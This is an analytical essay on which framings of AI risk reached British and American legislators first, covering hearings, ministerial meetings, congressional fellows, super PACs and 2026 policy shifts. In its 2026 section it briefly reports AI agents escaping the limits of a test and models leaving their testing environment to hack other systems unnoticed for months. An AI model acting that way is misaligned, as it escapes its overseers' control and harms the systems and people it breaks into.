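Legislators in Britain and the United States seldom heard a small group's definition of AI risk first. By the time ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in 2024, company executives, famous scientists, trade unions and civil rights leaders had been giving governments conflicting accounts of what sort of problem AI was for more than a year. Which definition legislators heard first matters if Baumgartner and Jones are right that an early definition of an issue can last for decades.

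### Six framings of AI

| Framing | What legislators hear | Who mainly promotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | People may be unable to control systems more capable than themselves | ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety, some leading scientists and, at times, the heads of AI companies |
| Present harms | AI already discriminates, produces sexual deepfakes and endangers children | Civil rights and privacy groups, children's charities, many academics |
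| Jobs | Workers will lose their income or work under constant monitoring | Trade unions and many legislators |
| Misuse and national security | Criminals or hostile states will use AI for cyberattacks or weapons | Defence officials, security think tanks, AI companies |
| Competition with China | Any delay will hand China the lead | AI and chip companies, members of both US parties |
| Innovation at risk | Heavy or inconsistent rules will hold back a useful technology | Trade associations, free-market think tanks |

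One person can hold several of these views. Robert Atkinson founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that considers many fears about AI overblown. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) lists mass unemployment and unhealthy attachment to chatbots among the concerns that need no new policy. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Atkinson said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but also called for serious federal funding of AI safety research (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

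The innovation framing is often an argument about who should make the rules. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) warns that state laws on algorithmic discrimination will affect the market across state lines, and that Congress will therefore have to override or suspend some of them.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) names three prominent framings of AI policy in the United States (economic, geopolitical and ethical) and does not list extinction as a separate one.

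State legislators seem to have been open to more than one framing at first. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes a field experiment in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did. Arguments about ethical harm engaged them as much as arguments about economic competitiveness, in both parties. This is encouraging for small groups, since even they can find true stories about people AI has harmed. But an established think tank sent these emails, and an unknown group might have got less interest.

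### The order of arrival

| Date | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–22 | Congress passes AI provisions, mostly in defence laws | |
| May 2023 | The head of OpenAI testifies in the Senate | The Prime Minister meets the heads of three AI companies |
| July–August 2023 | Scientists warn senators about loss of control | A Commons committee lists twelve challenges for governing AI |
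| September–December 2023 | Nine closed Senate forums | International AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |
| 2024 | Senate hearings on journalism, election deepfakes and company insiders | ControlAI begins its briefings |
| 2025 | A House committee on China hears about superintelligence | Ministers hold talks on AI and copyright |
| January 2026 | | Two Lords debates on superintelligence |
| September 2026 | Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence | Alex Sobel introduces ControlAI's bill |

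National security came first in American law. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) analysed 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that most came from the annual defence authorisation acts. This count probably overstates how much members worried about security, because the defence act passes every year and most other bills fail.

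OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*, eight more hearings and three Senate briefings followed, on subjects including human rights, global competition and intellectual property. Witnesses routinely urged Congress to regulate the riskiest uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients or reviewing asylum applications.

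Altman's hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee called "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach lists the 21 witnesses, 17 of whom appeared at the first five hearings. Eight of the 17 worked for technology companies, and Leach links two professors to the industry. The other seven were three academics, three people from news and broadcasting, and New Hampshire's secretary of state, and no campaign group on AI risk testified.

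Leach argues that executives spread three beliefs at these hearings: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies have to build it if American values are to prevail. Senators did express all three, but Leach's quotations do not always show who influenced whom. At the third hearing, an Nvidia executive said the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, four months earlier. Senators and executives may both have picked it up from the news.

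Loss of control also came up early. The witnesses at the second hearing, in July 2023, were Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and two eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That spring, Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI companies to pause their most advanced work for at least six months. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He was responding to a proposal like the institute's, so the institute had influenced what the senators discussed, but it had not persuaded him to act.

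### The closed forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private forums on AI on 13 September 2023. Most participants were technology executives, according to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, and everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023) counted only three participants from research, ethics or advocacy, one of whom was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. That count leaves out the trade union and civil rights leaders who also attended.

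Most of the framings had their own session in the later forums. The second forum covered innovation and the third covered the workforce, with elections and privacy in November. Sessions on "doomsday scenarios" and national security were held on the same day in December. Attending a forum gave a group some access, but so many framings were presented in three months that no group could hope to determine how senators saw the subject.

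Ordinary hearings were not much easier for campaigners to get into. On the day of the last two forums, a House subcommittee heard from two trade associations, a think tank economist, a Stanford law professor and a Harvard fellow in responsible AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2023). Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that 2,136 people lobbied on AI in 2023 for clients in 17 industries, and that technology companies accounted for only about a fifth of them.

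### Britain in 2023

Britain's Prime Minister heard warnings that AI could cause human extinction before most MPs did. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. That November he hosted an international summit on the risks of the most advanced AI. ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians only in late 2024.

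The Commons committee on science and technology took a broader view in August 2023, when it published a list of twelve challenges in governing AI. Bias came first, privacy second and existential risk last. The order may not have been a ranking, but a member who read the list would have seen extinction as one concern among many.

### What analyses of speeches and bills find

Studies that count what legislators say and write about AI each cover only part of the subject. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks discussed in US state legislative committee reports with those in a sample of research on how people interact with computers. About 48 percent of the research discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values, but none of the committee reports did. The reports gave much more attention to problems such as algorithmic bias.

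*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines how members of 33 parliaments talk about AI and work. Job and income losses accounted for 53.1 percent of what they said about threats, and control of workers by AI accounted for 19.5 percent. National competitiveness and innovation accounted for 37.8 percent of what they said about opportunities. Because the study covers only work, it cannot show whether legislators worry more about jobs than about extinction.

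In the same study, when members called for rules or restrictions, the most common topic was protection for copyright, the media and the creative industries, at 36.1 percent, ahead of the use of algorithms to manage workers. Publishers and musicians had organisations and a body of law long before ChatGPT, so they could make a specific request as soon as the issue arose.

There is less evidence on Congress. IDDP's *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023) reviewed bills on generative AI, which produces text and images, and found that they acknowledged both near-term harms and existential risk but took a scattered approach to them. The review left out several subjects, including intellectual property and financial services. *What Washington says about AGI* used one AI model to research every member's public statements and another to score them. It found that few members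 publicly took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, seriously, and that those who did were not concentrated in either party. According to the post, the scores are noisy and politicians often change their minds.

### Extinction at a hearing about China

A small group can gain lawmakers' attention by presenting its concern in terms a committee already accepts. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China took testimony from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes members' reactions. Representative Jill Tokuda told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats the country faced, and asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control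 of its own systems. Representative Dusty Johnson thought the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many members.

The questions are good evidence that the testimony changed what members said that day, since Tokuda referred to it directly. It might have been much harder to get the same members to attend a hearing on extinction. But the two framings can support opposite policies, because companies should build faster if the main danger is losing to China and slow down if it is losing control. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi quotes another observer who saw both dangers in the hearing, along with mass unemployment, as interlocking challenges.

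No single account of AI risk had replaced the others by the April 2026 roundtable, where Atkinson and Beall spoke. According to the news report on Min's site, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic deepfakes and a third about AI systems that might refuse to let US forces use lethal force. Others raised energy use and domestic unrest. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not address the security risks, an argument that would also suit a member who cared only about China.

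### Whom British ministers meet

ControlAI's briefings gave it access to backbenchers and peers, but ministers decide most of what the British government does. From October 2024 to December 2025, ministers across all departments had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to a count by lgonza and a co-author. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then led on AI, accounted for 314 of the industry meetings, or about five a week, and had none with ControlAI. It heard 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice, and met Google and its DeepMind laboratory 37 times, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices.

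Both authors have ties to ControlAI, so the figures need checking against the department's own lists. ControlAI appears in none of the five lists for the period. The 8.7 figure is harder to reproduce. In DSIT (2026), which covers October to December 2025, about 75 entries mention AI. Between 15 and 20 of them are with universities, research institutes, charities, a trade union or a regulator, depending on how one counts people such as Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also runs a company. That is three or four industry meetings for each meeting with anyone else. lgonza's total for non-industry voices is only 28 over five quarters, so it must leave out most academics.

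About 18 of the 75 meetings were about data centres and other infrastructure, and AI safety or AI regulation appears in only four entries. One of those four was with the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 extinction statement ControlAI shows to parliamentarians. A group with ControlAI's main concern could therefore get a meeting with the AI minister, though the Center had famous signatories and a much longer record than ControlAI.

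Ministers also heard other framings of AI risk. According to DSIT (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, discussed AI safety and regulation in October 2024 with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. His round table on AI and jobs in May 2025 included the Trades Union Congress, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google DeepMind and McKinsey (DSIT (2025)). Between July and September 2025, he and his successor held three large meetings at which publishers, musicians and AI companies argued about copyright (DSIT (2025)).

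Companies could get repeat meetings much more often. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) lists 15 meetings between Kyle and seven American companies in the first three months of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. Four were with Anthropic, and DSIT (2025) gives the same number. The Liberal Democrats' spokesperson complained that Kyle should have been supporting British businesses instead.

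Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, based on documents released under freedom of information law, reports that Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 19 days after Labour won the 2024 election. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Ministers who ask a company to comment on draft policy give it a kind of access that ControlAI has had only with backbenchers.

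These lists do not cover MPs' meetings, special advisers or informal contact, and a technology minister has ordinary reasons to meet technology companies. Later counts will also need different records, because the government dissolved the department in July 2026 and moved the AI minister to the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Howse and Figueiredo's *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government* (2026).

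### The dispute over fellows in Congress

A group can also shape what an office hears first by paying for someone to work there. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was funding AI fellows in federal agencies, think tanks and congressional offices. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation had also funded research on catastrophic risks from AI for years.

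The critics thought fellows from this network would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that people already suffered. They also thought some of the remedies, especially licences for the most advanced models, would protect leading AI companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large grant in its early years, which made the second complaint more plausible.

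Horizon describes its programme as nonpartisan. Its defenders could add that an office chooses whether to take a fellow, supervises the work and can ignore the advice. Congress also had few staff who understood AI. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Without Horizon's fellows, offices might have relied more on the ones funded by those companies.

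The claim that extinction risk crowded out present harms is easier to test than the fellows' motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future systems instead of present ones, and finds the claim largely unsupported. It cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who dealt with current problems while critically examining proposals about future ones. One governor is not much evidence, but the state committee reports also support the finding, since they ignored the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 to make platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, but had passed no comparable law against loss of control.

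The critics could still be right about particular offices. A staffer who spends a month on a licensing scheme has a month less for a privacy bill, and counting laws would not reveal a bill that nobody had time to write. The theory of legislative subsidy implies that a fellow has the most effect where the member already cares about the subject, so a fairer comparison would be between offices that took a fellow and similar offices that wanted one but did not get one.

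### What changed in the summer of 2026

Loss of control became much more prominent in Congress and Parliament after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons committee that had put existential risk last in 2023 wrote to the AI minister about the incident (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In the United States, Rep. Greg Casar's *Letter to Speaker Johnson requesting AI hearings* says that Anthropic's models had also left their testing environment and hacked others three times, and that the company took months to notice.

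Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The following week, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Common Dreams reports that Sanders cited the warning and said, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence". Sanders had already announced the bill, so the resignation strengthened his case but did not prompt the legislation.

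Coxon seems to have had more effect on other senators. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources close to the talks who said the resignation was a large part of why Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. If so, one company employee helped persuade three senior senators to negotiate within days. Campaigners had been making much the same argument for years, but legislators could dismiss them as outsiders.

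Small groups still mattered after these events. Sanders planned a private briefing for colleagues with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the July attack. Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement about extinction before ControlAI began, was calling for the power to shut AI systems down and, with one other member, leading a push for a House select committee on AI. Lieu studied computer science and may have needed no persuading, but an ally who signs early can be valuable years later, when colleagues start to take an interest.

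### Companies change what they ask for

In 2026 lawmakers were still hearing from the companies that had testified first, but the companies' message had changed. In 2023 IBM's witness had asked the Senate to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI emailed several congressional offices to ask for "foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse, and said publicly that it wanted mandatory national requirements. It was also willing to build global standards that might slow its own progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called that plan "regulatory capture".

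The first witnesses strongly backed regulating only the uses of AI, but that idea lost ground within about three years. This supports Hemesath and Wenzelburger's expectation that early definitions of a poorly understood technology are fragile. The national security account has lasted better. The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models is about security, and the White House shared the details with a handful of technology companies before anyone else. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from left and right had to write and ask for them.

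An AI company can also contact more offices in a day than a small group can visit in a year. When a company asks for rules that campaigners also want, both may help shape the new law, but the company is better placed to influence the details.

### Super PACs and the midterms

Some of the industry's money supported the opposite argument. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, wanted a single light federal standard instead of differing state laws. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had also funded Fairshake, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. So legislators could hear OpenAI ask for safety laws while its president paid to defeat candidates who favoured strict ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival organisation that supports safeguards.

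In Molly White's combined tally of crypto and AI committees, the side that wanted lighter rules lost most of the competitive races called by the morning after the November 2026 elections. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won for many reasons, so a group that backed several winners may have helped none of them.

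The new majority could still change who gets access. The proposed select committee would have subpoena power and its own staff, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, was reportedly open to creating it. Members of existing committees may resist giving up their jurisdiction over parts of AI policy. If Democrats create the select committee, its chair will have to decide which account of AI risk to take up first, and a group that already knows Lieu or his co-leader, Bill Foster, will have an advantage.

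AI is not yet a partisan issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and debates over enacted AI laws to examine what makes a new issue partisan. It describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan. In September Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, was demanding answers from OpenAI about the July attack while Sanders planned a ban. A group concerned about extinction still has time to make its case to both parties, which Jerry Brito regretted not having done for cryptocurrency. It may not have long, since the bans most in the news come from the left.

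### The Prime Minister's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the call, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. ControlAI had been urging British politicians to worry about this for two years and had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May.

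The connection between ControlAI's campaign and Burnham's position is weaker than it looks. His government rejected ControlAI's bill in September, and Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles before a British AI law. By then he could have heard the same warning from the heads of the AI companies, or through Coxon's resignation or the news about OpenAI's agents. ControlAI's 125 supporters may have made it safer for a prime minister to raise the subject, but nobody can tell how much he needed their backing.

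Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. ControlAI's influence would be easier to see in the text of this agreement, but the list omits a ban on developing superintelligence, which is what the group most wants. OpenAI and Anthropic were already asking for rules on safety and outside testing.
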